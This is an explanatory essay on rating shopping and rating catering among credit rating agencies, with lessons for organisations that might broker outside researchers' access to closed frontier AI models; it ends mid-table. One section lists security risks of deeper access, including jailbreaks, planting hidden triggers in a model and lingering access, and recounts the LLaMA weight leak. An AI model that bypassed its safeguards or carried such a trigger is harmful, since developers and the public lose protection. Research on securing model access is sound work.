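# Rating shopping and lowered standards when certifiers compete for clients, and what it means for brokers of access to frontier AI models

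## Certifiers, the clients who pay them, and brokers of access to AI models

A certifier judges a product, firm or person, and other people rely on its judgement. Examples include credit rating agencies, auditors, vehicle inspection garages and the offices that vet applicants for sensitive jobs. In many of these trades, several bodies can grant the same approval, and the party being judged chooses which one to ask. Economists and regulators have long worried that standards may fall when clients can choose their certifier.

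The fullest evidence comes from the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to mortgage investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Access to AI models may become a new case. Companies keep most of their strongest models closed, outside researchers want to examine them, and several proposals would let independent organisations decide which researchers get access. If researchers could choose among several such organisations, the organisations would be in a position similar to that of the rating agencies.

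### What a certifier sells

Someone buying a mortgage investment cannot check ten thousand home loans, so a certifier examines the investment once on behalf of all the buyers. The certifier is often also allowed to see information that nobody else may see. Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), point to the many industries in which independent auditors review a firm's confidential information and then publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

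A certificate is useful to a client only if other people believe it, which gives the certifier a reason to be careful. But the client would still rather pass than fail, and is often the one paying the certifier.

The client asks for a certificate, the payer funds it, and the user acts on it. When a diner buys a restaurant guide, the diner is both payer and user, and the restaurant has no say. When a company hires an auditor, the company is both client and payer, and the users are its shareholders and lenders. Falling standards are mainly a worry in the second arrangement, because the people harmed by a bad judgement do not choose who makes it.

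### Ratings, and who pays for them

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA down to D for default, with pluses and minuses in between, and Moody's uses its own letters for much the same scale. One step on the scale, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. A borrower rated a notch lower usually pays more interest. Some notches matter more than others. For example, many investment funds are not allowed to hold anything rated below BBB-minus.

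John Moody began selling ratings to investors in 1909. According to Lawrence White's brief history for the Mercatus Center, the large agencies switched in the early 1970s to charging issuers, the companies, banks and governments that sell bonds. This issuer-pays arrangement is still the norm, although White told the US Senate after the crisis that three smaller agencies were still charging investors.

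When investors paid for ratings, those who had not bought the agencies' books could get the ratings from those who had, as the magazine Financial History (2015) recounts. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) compares charging investors with charging issuers in a formal model. It finds that charging investors is efficient if the agency can stop this free-riding, and that otherwise the market produces too few ratings. Charging issuers solved that problem, but it made the issuer the agency's paying client as well as the party being judged. The issuer also usually decides which of its ratings the public sees, as Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp pointed out in a column for the economists' network CEPR. They add that issuers had been paying since the 1970s and that upgrades outnumbered downgrades for most of that time, which makes it hard to blame the whole crisis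 on who paid.

Governments use ratings too. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) based securities dealers' capital requirements on the ratings of their bonds. It feared that dealers would get around the rule by going to unreliable agencies, so it created an official category, the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", and immediately included Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted only four more firms, without publishing criteria or explaining its refusals, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the number to the original three. White (2010) argues in *Markets* that regulators had in effect outsourced their judgement to these three firms, which all but guaranteed that any mistakes the firms made would do serious damage.

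S&P, Moody's and Fitch still dominate the ratings market. They issued 96% of all ratings in the SEC's count for the year to mid-2012 (*S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market*, Inside Mortgage Finance, 2012). Fitch is a distant third behind Moody's and S&P overall, but the order varies by market, and Fitch ranked first for mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities in the second quarter of 2026 (Bancroft, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*, 2026). Official recognition also still matters. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) said it had applied at clients' request.

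The investments at the centre of the crisis were mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from homeowners' monthly mortgage payments. A bank gathers home loans into a pool and sells bonds against it, normally in slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a $100 million pool has a bottom slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a top slice of $80 million. If defaults cost the pool $12 million, the bottom slice loses all $5 million, the middle slice loses $7 million and the top slice loses nothing. Because the lower slices absorb losses first, a pool of mediocre loans can yield a large AAA bond.

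A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, also pools and slices debt, but the pool holds bonds instead of loans, often the middle slices of many different mortgage securities. Its top slice is safe if only a few of those middle slices fail, but not if they all fail together. The rating therefore depends on an estimate of how strongly defaults are correlated, and the agencies had no track record for these products on which to base one. Skreta and Veldkamp list underestimating that correlation among the possible honest mistakes behind the crisis. This puts a certifier in a difficult position, because two competent analysts can grade the same CDO differently.

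### Why researchers want into closed models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A model is closed if its developer does not release its weights, the billions of learned numbers used to compute its output. Outsiders can then use the model only through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it questions and receive answers.

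That leaves the developer as the main judge of its own product, and it can also deny access to critics. Kevin Klyman and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading developers for Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) and found that none comprehensively protected outside researchers. Some researchers had to either wait on access programmes that did not reply or break the terms of service and risk losing their accounts. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, describe developers as gatekeepers who are free to favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens their business less.

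How much access a researcher needs depends on the work. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and found that lack of access often held research back, but that the kind of access people needed differed greatly from one field to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the range into three levels:

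- Black-box access means sending the model questions and reading its answers, sometimes along with its written-out reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens the whole system, including the internal activity behind each answer and the ability to train the model further.

Deeper access to a model allows better tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request, or does badly at it, may still be capable of it, and testers often cannot tell just by questioning the model. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Time also limits testing. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

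Some outsiders are more interested in using the models than in studying them. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, predicted that public models would be three to six months behind companies' internal models, and argued that safety researchers outside the companies would therefore miss out on a great deal of useful AI labour. Such outsiders are also potential clients for anyone who can arrange access.

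### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers do have something to protect. The most detailed account of the dangers of outside access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. It draws on three workshops and on consultations, with 39 experts in all, some from AI companies. The report argues for more outside testing under better controls, although Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

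The RUSI researchers name seven categories of security risk and rate how much each type of access to a model adds to them. The types range from plain queries to access to the tools and computers the model runs on, and include access to its internals, its settings, and its training and evaluation data. The researchers count six types in their summary, list seven in the chapter that defines them, and have eight rows in their final matrix.

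| Risk | What happens | Access that carries a "high" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the model, by taking the weights or by training a copy on its answers | Reading internals |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | Training data |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger | Changing internals |
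| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets the model to ignore its safeguards | Queries; changing internals |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks by mistake | Reading internals; training data; evaluation data |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals a researcher's login | Computing infrastructure |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period and an intruder uses it | Changing internals; connected tools; computing infrastructure |

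They treat an eighth item, weaponisation, as an outcome, in which someone uses the model to do real harm, such as a cyberattack. The ratings are expert judgements that they call indicative, and they say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Even so, plain queries rate "high" for jailbreaks in the table, which counts against the idea that shallow access is harmless.

Most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve outside researchers, but one did. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had vetted the researchers but had not restricted what they could download, and even good vetting protects very little once the files are on someone else's computer.

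### What an access broker would do

An access broker is an organisation that stands between AI developers and outside researchers and decides who gets access to a model, and on what conditions. Its four tasks would all arise in a single application for access, such as one from a university group that wants to examine a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

The broker first vets the applicants by checking who they are, what they plan to do and whether they can be trusted with what they learn. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, treats such vetting as necessary before researchers get access to sensitive parts of a system. Next the broker sets security requirements, which might include hardware login keys and a workspace that blocks file exports. Then it negotiates with the developer over which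 version of the model the group can use, how deep the access goes, how long it lasts and how freely the group can publish. Once the work starts, the broker monitors use by keeping logs, investigating odd patterns of queries and making sure that logins expire on the last day.

The RUSI report includes nearly all of these controls in some form, but Hurel and colleagues assign each one either to the developer or to the developer and evaluator jointly, with no role for a third body. Harrington and Vermeulen, by contrast, recommend an independent mechanism to select and vet researchers, share out subsidised access, and authorise the use of models, data and documents, because they think developers should not make the final decision on who studies them.

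A broker can admit someone it should have refused (a false approval) or refuse someone it should have admitted (a false refusal). A false approval may lead to a widely known leak, but a false refusal is hard to notice because the study never happens and the flaw it would have found stays undiscovered.

In the terms used for bonds, the researcher is both the client and the party being judged. The developer is the main user of the broker's decision, which also affects everyone whom a stolen or misused model could hurt. It is still undecided who would pay the broker. Harrington and Vermeulen mention existing public bodies and an industry-funded organisation as options for running the scheme, and these would put the broker under quite different pressures.

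### Whether any brokers compete today

As of December 2026, no independent organisation appears to do all four tasks for frontier models, so there are no rivals to compare. Developers still decide for themselves, some through their own verification programmes. Most outside testing still goes through an API, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The two early exceptions were small. One person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later spent six days inside OpenAI after an incident there. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the plan falls well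 short of what the company promised.

These groups are evaluators who want access themselves and do not decide whether others get it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings. It addresses this demand to the AI companies, which hold the power.

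A few arrangements cover part of a broker's job. Under the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, researchers applied to the National Science Foundation, a public funder, for computing power and model credits that companies had donated. Harrington and Vermeulen record that Anthropic's share went to ten researchers on climate projects and excluded research on its model Claude. The nonprofit OpenMined builds software that lets a researcher get answers from a proprietary system without seeing anything else in it. In the deployments described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the system's owner could still approve or reject every question. In the United States, the government may be taking over decisions about access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that a source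 told CNBC a new White House programme would decide which companies can use new models. A single official gatekeeper has its own faults, but it leaves no one the option of choosing a more lenient one.

Brokers do not yet exist, and they may not compete if they do, so any forecast of their conduct has to rely on evidence about other certifiers. Existing proposals differ in how much competition they would allow. Percy Liang and colleagues suggested a single review board that would advise developers and leave them the final decision. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed giving several organisations an API key each, which they would share with researchers in their own networks, taking responsibility for any misuse. Harrington and Vermeulen also report this idea. It would let a researcher turned down by one organisation try another.

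## Rating shopping: picking the best of several honest opinions

Rating shopping means obtaining several opinions and using only the most favourable. A bank that plans to sell a mortgage bond might ask three agencies what grade each would give it, hear AA from two and AAA from the third, and pay only the third to publish its rating. All three agencies gave their honest opinion, but investors see a grade that two of them thought was too high.

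*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), which deals with loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating, attributes this kind of inflation to the unintentional errors that occur in any rating process, not to agencies giving in to conflicts of interest. Rating catering, in which an agency lowers its standard to win a client, is a separate problem, though both can happen in the same deal.

Before the crisis, shopping was easy and hard for outsiders to see. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) describes the usual procedure. An issuer proposed a structure for a bond to an agency and asked for a "shadow rating", which stayed private unless the issuer paid to make it official. If the grade was disappointing, the issuer could try a competitor, or add slightly more low-risk assets and ask again. After such a change, the first grade no longer applied to the bond,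 so it did not count as a withheld rating of the final version.

### How far the best opinion overstates

Suppose each agency's rating equals the bond's true grade plus an independent random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. A single rating is then right on average. Two ratings differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s. Their midpoint is still right on average, and the higher rating is half the gap above it, so an issuer who publishes only the higher one overstates the grade by an average of s/√π, or about 0.56s. Publishing only the highest of three ratings overstates it by about 0.85s on average.

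| Opinions obtained | Average overstatement in notches if s = 1 | If s = 3 | If s = 3 and errors have correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The last column allows for agencies that make similar mistakes. Each agency's error then has a part that all the agencies share and a part of its own. If the correlation between errors is r, the agency's own part has standard deviation s√(1 − r). Picking the best opinion selects the most favorable of these separate parts but doesn't change the shared part, so the bias from shopping is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it. The ratings can still be inaccurate. If every agency underestimates how often mortgages default together, all the ratings are too high, and the issuer has little reason to shop because the first agency it asks will already be too generous.

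Data from the mortgage boom give a rough estimate of the bias. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, compared the grades that different agencies gave to the same securities. S&P and Moody's agreed exactly on 16,806 of 23,839 tranches, and the difference between their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.88 notches. For two agencies with normal errors, the best-of-two bias equals that standard deviation divided by √(2π), or 0.35 notches. This is probably too low, because the comparison includes only ratings that issuers chose to publish, and the grades that differed most may have gone unpublished.

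A third of a notch can still matter a lot near a cut-off. Suppose a bond's true grade is one notch below the minimum that a fund may hold, and let s be one notch. A single honest agency will wrongly pass the bond about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agency passes it rises to 29% with two agencies and 40% with three. Similarly, a researcher who falls just short of the standard for access would be more likely to be wrongly approved if they could apply to several access brokers in turn.

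### When hiding a rating pays

An issuer does not always gain by publishing only its best rating, because investors pay more for an asset when they are more certain about it. Skreta and Veldkamp asked when shopping is worthwhile, and in particular why it would have started to inflate ratings in the 2000s although issuers had been able to shop since the 1970s.

Their model has one issuer, two agencies and many investors. The issuer can buy a private rating from one agency and, after seeing it, decide whether to buy another from the second. Each rating equals the asset's true payoff plus noise that averages zero. The issuer then publishes neither rating, one or both, and pays a further fee for each one it publishes. Finally it auctions the asset. Investors state how much they would pay for each quantity, and everyone pays the single price at which demand equals supply:

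price = (E − ρVx) / R

E is the payoff investors expect after reading the published ratings, and V is the remaining variance, a measure of their uncertainty. R is the return on a safe investment, x is the number of shares for sale, and ρ is investors' dislike of risk.

Publishing a second rating always reduces V, which raises the price, but a bad rating also reduces E, which lowers it. Skreta and Veldkamp illustrate the model with an asset that pays 10 on average with a variance of 0.5, and with x = 2.5, ρ = 1, R = 1.03 and a publication fee of 0.3. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 and the two ratings are 10.1 and 9.9, the asset sells for 8.93 with only the better rating and 9.10 with both. Across 2.5 shares, the difference more than covers the extra fee, so the issuer publishes both. If the ratings are 11 and 9, publishing both still gives 9.10, because their average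 is the same. Publishing only the 11 gives 9.22, because investors take it at face value, so the issuer hides the 9.

Whether an issuer gains from shopping therefore depends on how much the ratings differ. Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset complex if its ratings are noisy. Agencies give almost the same forecast for a simple asset, so an issuer gains nothing by choosing between them. Above a certain level of complexity, the ratings differ enough to make shopping worthwhile, and bias increases with complexity.

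The full solution departs slightly from this pattern at the extremes. For a very simple asset, the issuer publishes only one rating because a second is not worth the fee, but this does little harm because the two would be nearly identical. For a very complex asset, the ratings contain so little information that the issuer stops buying them, so there are no ratings to inflate.

The mortgage boom fits this account reasonably well. Skreta and Veldkamp cite figures showing that issuers sold under $10 billion of CDOs backed by structured securities in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006. They also cite a study by Mason and Rosner, which found that complex CDOs defaulted much more often than simple corporate bonds with the same ratings. But the same pattern would appear if all the agencies had misjudged complex products in the same way.

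Shopping may also affect which assets get made. An issuer who must publish every rating prefers simple assets, because complex ones get noisier ratings, which leave investors more uncertain. But an issuer who can choose which ratings to publish may prefer a complex asset, because the better of two ratings is usually higher when ratings vary more.

Adding agencies increases the bias unless issuers ignore the new ones. If an issuer publishes only its most favourable rating, each further agency it consults gives it another chance of an error in its favour. Competition may also make private ratings cheaper and encourage issuers to collect more of them. New agencies can thus lower the quality of the ratings that investors see, even if they are as competent and honest as the old ones. The first few extra opinions add the most bias. Going from one opinion to two adds 0.56s, while going from nine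 to ten adds only about 0.05s.

### Whether investors see through it

All this assumes that investors never ask why a rating is missing. Skreta and Veldkamp defend the assumption for a period when assets are becoming more complex. Investors' experience came mainly from simple assets, whose ratings had been about right, and they would need a long record of complex assets to learn otherwise. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that rating shopping would fail if investors were fully sophisticated. Such investors would treat any missing rating as a terrible one, so an issuer with a mediocre rating would publish it to show that it was not terrible. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the very worst ratings hidden and investors correctly inferring that they are bad.

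Unravelling only works if investors know that a rating is missing. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) also assumes that agencies are honest, but makes investors fully rational. In its model, if everyone can see which agencies an issuer has approached, the issuer has to publish every rating it buys and shopping disappears. If requests are hidden, investors who see one good rating cannot tell whether the issuer also bought a bad one.

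In one of their examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 2 or nothing. Four projects in ten are good and always succeed, and the rest always fail. Each agency judges a project correctly 90% of the time. A project with one good rating has an 86% chance of success and is worth 1.71. If a second rating is bad, the chance falls back to 40% and the project is worth 0.80, less than it costs.

If investors can see an issuer's rating requests, the issuer buys one rating and goes ahead only if it is good. If they can't, an issuer with one good rating is tempted to buy another, since a second good rating would raise the price and the issuer can hide a bad one. In the example it does so 68% of the time. By Sangiorgi and Spatt's pricing formula, investors who see a single good rating will then pay about 1.43. That is too little for an issuer that stopped at one rating, whose project is worth 1.71,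 and too much for an issuer hiding a bad rating, whose project is worth 0.80. The failure rate among projects showing a single good rating rises from 14% to 29%.

So investors are suspicious enough to break even on average, but they can't tell which projects are bad, and some of their money goes into projects that nobody should have funded. Issuers are also worse off, because they buy more ratings than are useful and can't prove that they have stopped buying. Sangiorgi and Spatt compare issuers to students who may report only their best exam score and so take the exam too many times.

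Agencies gain from secrecy because a second rating is more valuable to an issuer that can hide a bad result, so they can charge more for it. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, when each agency can choose whether to reveal rating requests, full openness does not last, because the agency with higher costs does better by offering a secret rating at a higher fee.

They conclude that issuers should have to disclose the preliminary ratings they receive. The SEC proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it, and the disclosure rule that took effect in June 2015 did not cover preliminary ratings that an issuer decided not to use. Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that such a rule would be easy to enforce, because informal advice is hard to distinguish from a rating and a small change to a bond makes an earlier rating obsolete.

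### Evidence from mortgage securities

Researchers cannot observe the ratings that issuers discarded, so they look for indirect evidence, such as securities with a single rating, whose issuers may have hidden others. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 30,499 tranches held by 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007. About 6% had one rating, 59% had two and 27% had three, and most of the remainder had none.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found a pattern consistent with rating shopping once they allowed for the type of security and the year of issue. A tranche with one rating was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than one with three. Among AAA tranches the gap was 13.8 points, but it shrank to 7.7 points and lost statistical significance when the comparison was with tranches that had two ratings. The unadjusted figures run the other way. By January 2008 the agencies had downgraded 12.8% of the tranches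 with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. But roughly three-quarters of the tranches with three ratings were home equity securities, which did especially badly, while three-quarters of those with one rating were other residential mortgage securities.

This result deserves some caution because it changes sign when the controls are added, but other evidence points the same way. S&P was the only rater for 70% of the single-rated tranches, and these were the most likely to be downgraded. Its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which analysts at the time called lenient. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005 and put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, 14 of those deals had no rating from any other agency. The issuers seem to have picked a lenient method, which is easier than relying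 on a chance error in their favor.

He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, also found higher losses on mortgage tranches with a single rating, but only on those rated below AAA. The yields on those tranches predicted their later losses, while the yields on tranches with several ratings did not. This suggests that investors had some idea that an issuer with a lone rating may have shopped for it.

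Shopping explains much less about the AAA tranches, where most of the money was. He and colleagues report that 93% of them had two or three AAA ratings, and that those ratings agreed 97% of the time. An issuer has little reason to hide a rating when every agency it asks gives AAA. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA CDO tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one, which shopping alone would not produce. Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves say it is not clear that shopping led to the collapse, since more than 80% of the tranches in their sample had at least two ratings.

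### Evidence from corporate bonds

Agencies disagree less about ordinary companies than about CDOs, so shopping should be weaker in corporate bonds. Early studies reached opposite conclusions. Maehlmann, in *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?*, found strong evidence that American issuers went to Fitch for a third rating when they expected it to be favourable. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, tested shopping against two other explanations for extra ratings and found support only for one of those two, that issuers want the extra rating mainly because regulations attach consequences to it.

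Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, used a more direct test. He measured whether each agency had tended to rate a firm's existing bonds higher or lower than its rivals did, and then looked at which agencies rated the firm's new bonds. Results in the paper's *Internet Appendix* show that when a new bond had only one rating, the agency most generous to the firm was 12 to 18 percentage points more likely to be the rater than the least generous one, depending on the controls. For bonds with two ratings, the difference was 2 or 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

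An agency that is generous to a firm also tends to stay generous. In roughly four cases out of five, an agency on the generous side had also been generous to the same firm the year before. An issuer can therefore choose a favourable agency from its record without asking for a preliminary rating, and a rule requiring issuers to disclose such requests would not catch this. Issuers can recognise strictness just as easily. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 report by Lucchetti that Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

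Kronlund found that issuers also delayed unfavourable ratings until they had sold the bond. S&P ratings that appeared after the sale were 0.06 to 0.31 notches lower, all else equal, and the gap was largest when Kronlund controlled for the order in which the ratings arrived. These gaps are small, as one would expect for bonds that are fairly easy to judge, and the signs of shopping were strongest among more complex bonds.

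Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default. Investors seem to have expected this, because they demanded higher yields on those bonds. But the number of ratings did not predict default within five years in a sample of about 59,000 bonds, nor did it predict yields. At least for corporate bonds, which agency the issuer chose matters more than how many it used, so studies that identify shopping only by counting ratings may miss much of it.

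## Rating catering: certifiers that lower their own standard to win business

Rating catering means that a certifier lowers its own standard to win or keep a client. A rating agency caters when it gives a bond a better grade than it thinks the bond deserves. For example, it might offer AA, hear from the bank that a competitor has offered AAA, and then find a reason to raise its own grade. In rating shopping, by contrast, the issuer picks among ratings that the agencies would have given anyway.

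The threat of shopping makes catering attractive, because an agency has less reason to please a client who has nowhere else to go. Two former Moody's managers described this pressure to the federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in testimony that Griffin and colleagues quote. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the group that rated mortgage-related CDOs, recalled refusing just one especially questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said banks were quite willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on a disputed point.

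Requiring issuers to disclose every rating they request would expose shopping, but it would not help much against catering, because all the ratings may be too high.

### When inflating a rating pays

A certifier that caters puts its reputation at risk. Its reputation rent is the future profit it would lose if it became known for bad judgements. Call this R. Let f be the extra fee it earns by inflating a judgement, and p the chance that someone exposes it. Inflating pays when

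f > p × R

With a fee of 1 and a 10% chance of exposure, the break-even rent is 10. A monopolist with a rent of 20 expects to lose 2 by inflating, so it stays honest. If competition cuts the rent to 8, the expected loss falls to 0.8, which is less than the fee, so the certifier does better by inflating.

Competition usually lowers fees too, so a certifier gains less from inflating a rating to win a job. Suppose every job earns the same profit f, and the certifier expects to win N more jobs, with distant ones counting for less. Then R = fN, f cancels out, and inflating is profitable when pN is less than 1. At a 10% chance of exposure, a certifier stays honest if it expects more than ten future jobs. So in this simple version, lower fees alone do no harm. Rivals weaken the incentive to be honest by taking future jobs, while the certifier still earns the full fee on the current one.

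A certifier may also lose more than one fee by refusing. If an unhappy client would take three jobs elsewhere, the certifier would lose 3 by refusing, and even a rent of 20 is not enough to keep it honest. This was a real concern in mortgage ratings, where a few banks arranged most of the deals. In a sample the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage business, and 11 accounted for 92% of the CDO deals.

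### Trusting investors and booms

Those SEC figures come from *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), which builds a formal model of this choice. In the model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and sometimes default. An agency analyses an investment, and its analysis is right more often than not. It then offers the issuer a good or a bad rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. If the agency rates an investment good against its own analysis and the investment defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

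The chance of exposure is therefore the chance that the agency's bad verdict was correct, multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If the agency's analysis is right 80% of the time and one bad investment in eight defaults, the chance of exposure is 10%. Defaults are rarer in a boom. If one bad investment in twenty defaults, the chance of exposure falls to 4%. A monopolist with a rent of 20 then expects to lose 0.8 by inflating a rating, so it will do so for a fee of 1 even without competition.

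Bolton and colleagues also divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Trusting investors may be fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the investments turn out, or whose rules tell them to buy anything with a high enough grade. Only trusting investors pay more because of an inflated rating, so an agency can charge more for one when there are more of them. As a simplified example, suppose an inflated rating would be worth 1 to the issuer if every investor believed it, and proportionally less if only some did. An agency with an expected loss of 0.8 from inflating will then inflate if more than 80% of investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues expect more trusting investors in booms, when checking an investment seems less worthwhile, so the fee for inflating rises while the risk of exposure falls.

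Their main result is that a market with two agencies can be less efficient than a market with one, even though two ratings could give investors more information. Most of the harm in the model comes from shopping, although people often cite the result as proof that competition makes agencies lie. A second agency gives the issuer another chance at a good rating to show trusting investors. Competition reduces the temptation to inflate in one respect, because a second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for it. The main version of the model also takes the cost of a lost reputation as given. In a two-period extension, where that cost depends on future profits, the single agency is more efficient in every case.

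The model probably overstates how well reputation deters agencies from inflating ratings. It assumes that after a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues call a somewhat extreme assumption. A real agency can claim it made an honest mistake, and investors often cannot prove otherwise. Inflating ratings is therefore more attractive, because the agency is less likely to be caught.

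### When reputation fails without a rival

The rating agencies had large profits to lose if they damaged their reputations. Bolton and colleagues cite press reports that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 and that its operating margins exceeded 50% for six years. If that risk were enough to keep a certifier honest, credit ratings should have been among the most reliable certifications.

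*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) explains how ratings can become inflated even without competition. In its model, reputation keeps a single agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time. If its reputation is good enough, it inflates every rating, because investors believe its ratings and it can charge a high price for them. The agency can then go through cycles of building trust with accurate ratings and using it up by inflating them.

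In the inequality, income from ordinary ratings adds to R but not to f. Suppose an agency has a rent of 8 from complex products and 12 from ordinary corporate bonds, and would lose both if exposed. At a 10% chance of exposure it expects to lose 2, so it refuses a fee of 1. If complex deals become so lucrative that inflating one brings in 3, the risk to its ordinary business is no longer enough to deter it. Mathis and colleagues offer some support from the mortgage market, where the proportion of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote, other things being equal. The same trend would appear if the agencies had sincerely grown more optimistic about housing.

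Some economists have more faith in reputation. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, present a model in which reputation ensures that ratings are sound, though some distortion remains because issuers can keep ratings to themselves. Cole and Cooley see regulators' reliance on ratings as a bigger problem than who pays for them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, take a position in between. They argue that the value of a reputation changes with fee income, default rates and the competition for good analysts, so the same agency may be careful in some years and careless in others. Theory alone can't settle whether the agencies catered before 2008.

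### Adjustments beyond the agency's own model

The main rival explanation is honest error. When the US government was about to sue it, Standard & Poor's (2013) said that its analysts had rated in good faith, that other agencies had independently given the same CDOs the same ratings, and that virtually everyone had failed to predict how bad the housing downturn would be. An agency that sincerely trusts a bad model will give AAA ratings that later collapse, just as an agency that lowers its standard to win business will. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the agency believed at the time.

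In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied this using data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The data came from one of the three major agencies, which they do not name, and included the output of the agency's own risk model. Such a model simulates defaults in a pool of debt many times and finds a level of losses that the pool should almost never exceed. For a seven-year AAA rating, for example, Fitch allowed a 0.08% chance of exceeding it. If that level is 30% of the pool, at most 70% of the deal can be AAA.

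Under the agency's model, an average of 63.4% of a deal qualified for AAA, but the agency gave AAA to 75.5%. Griffin and Tang call this difference, which averaged 12.1 percentage points, an adjustment. About 84% of the adjustments were upward. The average adjustment was smallest for deals issued in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year and reached 18.2 points in 2007. The agency added the most to deals with the lowest model output, raising the average AAA share in the bottom fifth from 42.6% to 69.4%. It added essentially nothing to deals in the top fifth.

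Agencies have always said that a committee makes the final decision and considers factors that a model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked whether such factors could explain the adjustments. The manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines added almost nothing to the explanation. Deals with more spare collateral, which should have earned a larger AAA share, got smaller adjustments. For 408 of the deals, they also compared the model with a separate analysis of cash flows, which did not justify the adjustments either. The agency later downgraded deals with larger adjustments more severely, although those deals should have performed better if the committees had known something useful.

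This rules out the simplest version of the honest-error defence, in which an agency followed a model that turned out to be wrong. It does not show why the agency departed from its model. A committee might sincerely have thought the model was too harsh on unusual deals, or come to see a AAA share of about 75% as normal. Griffin and Tang also found that adjustments were similar in size for deals rated by several agencies and for other deals, so their study provides no direct evidence that competition caused the adjustments.

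The adjustments also do a poor job of explaining which kinds of CDO collapsed, as the figures for each type show.

| What the CDO held | Average adjustment, in percentage points | Share of AAA tranches downgraded by mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|
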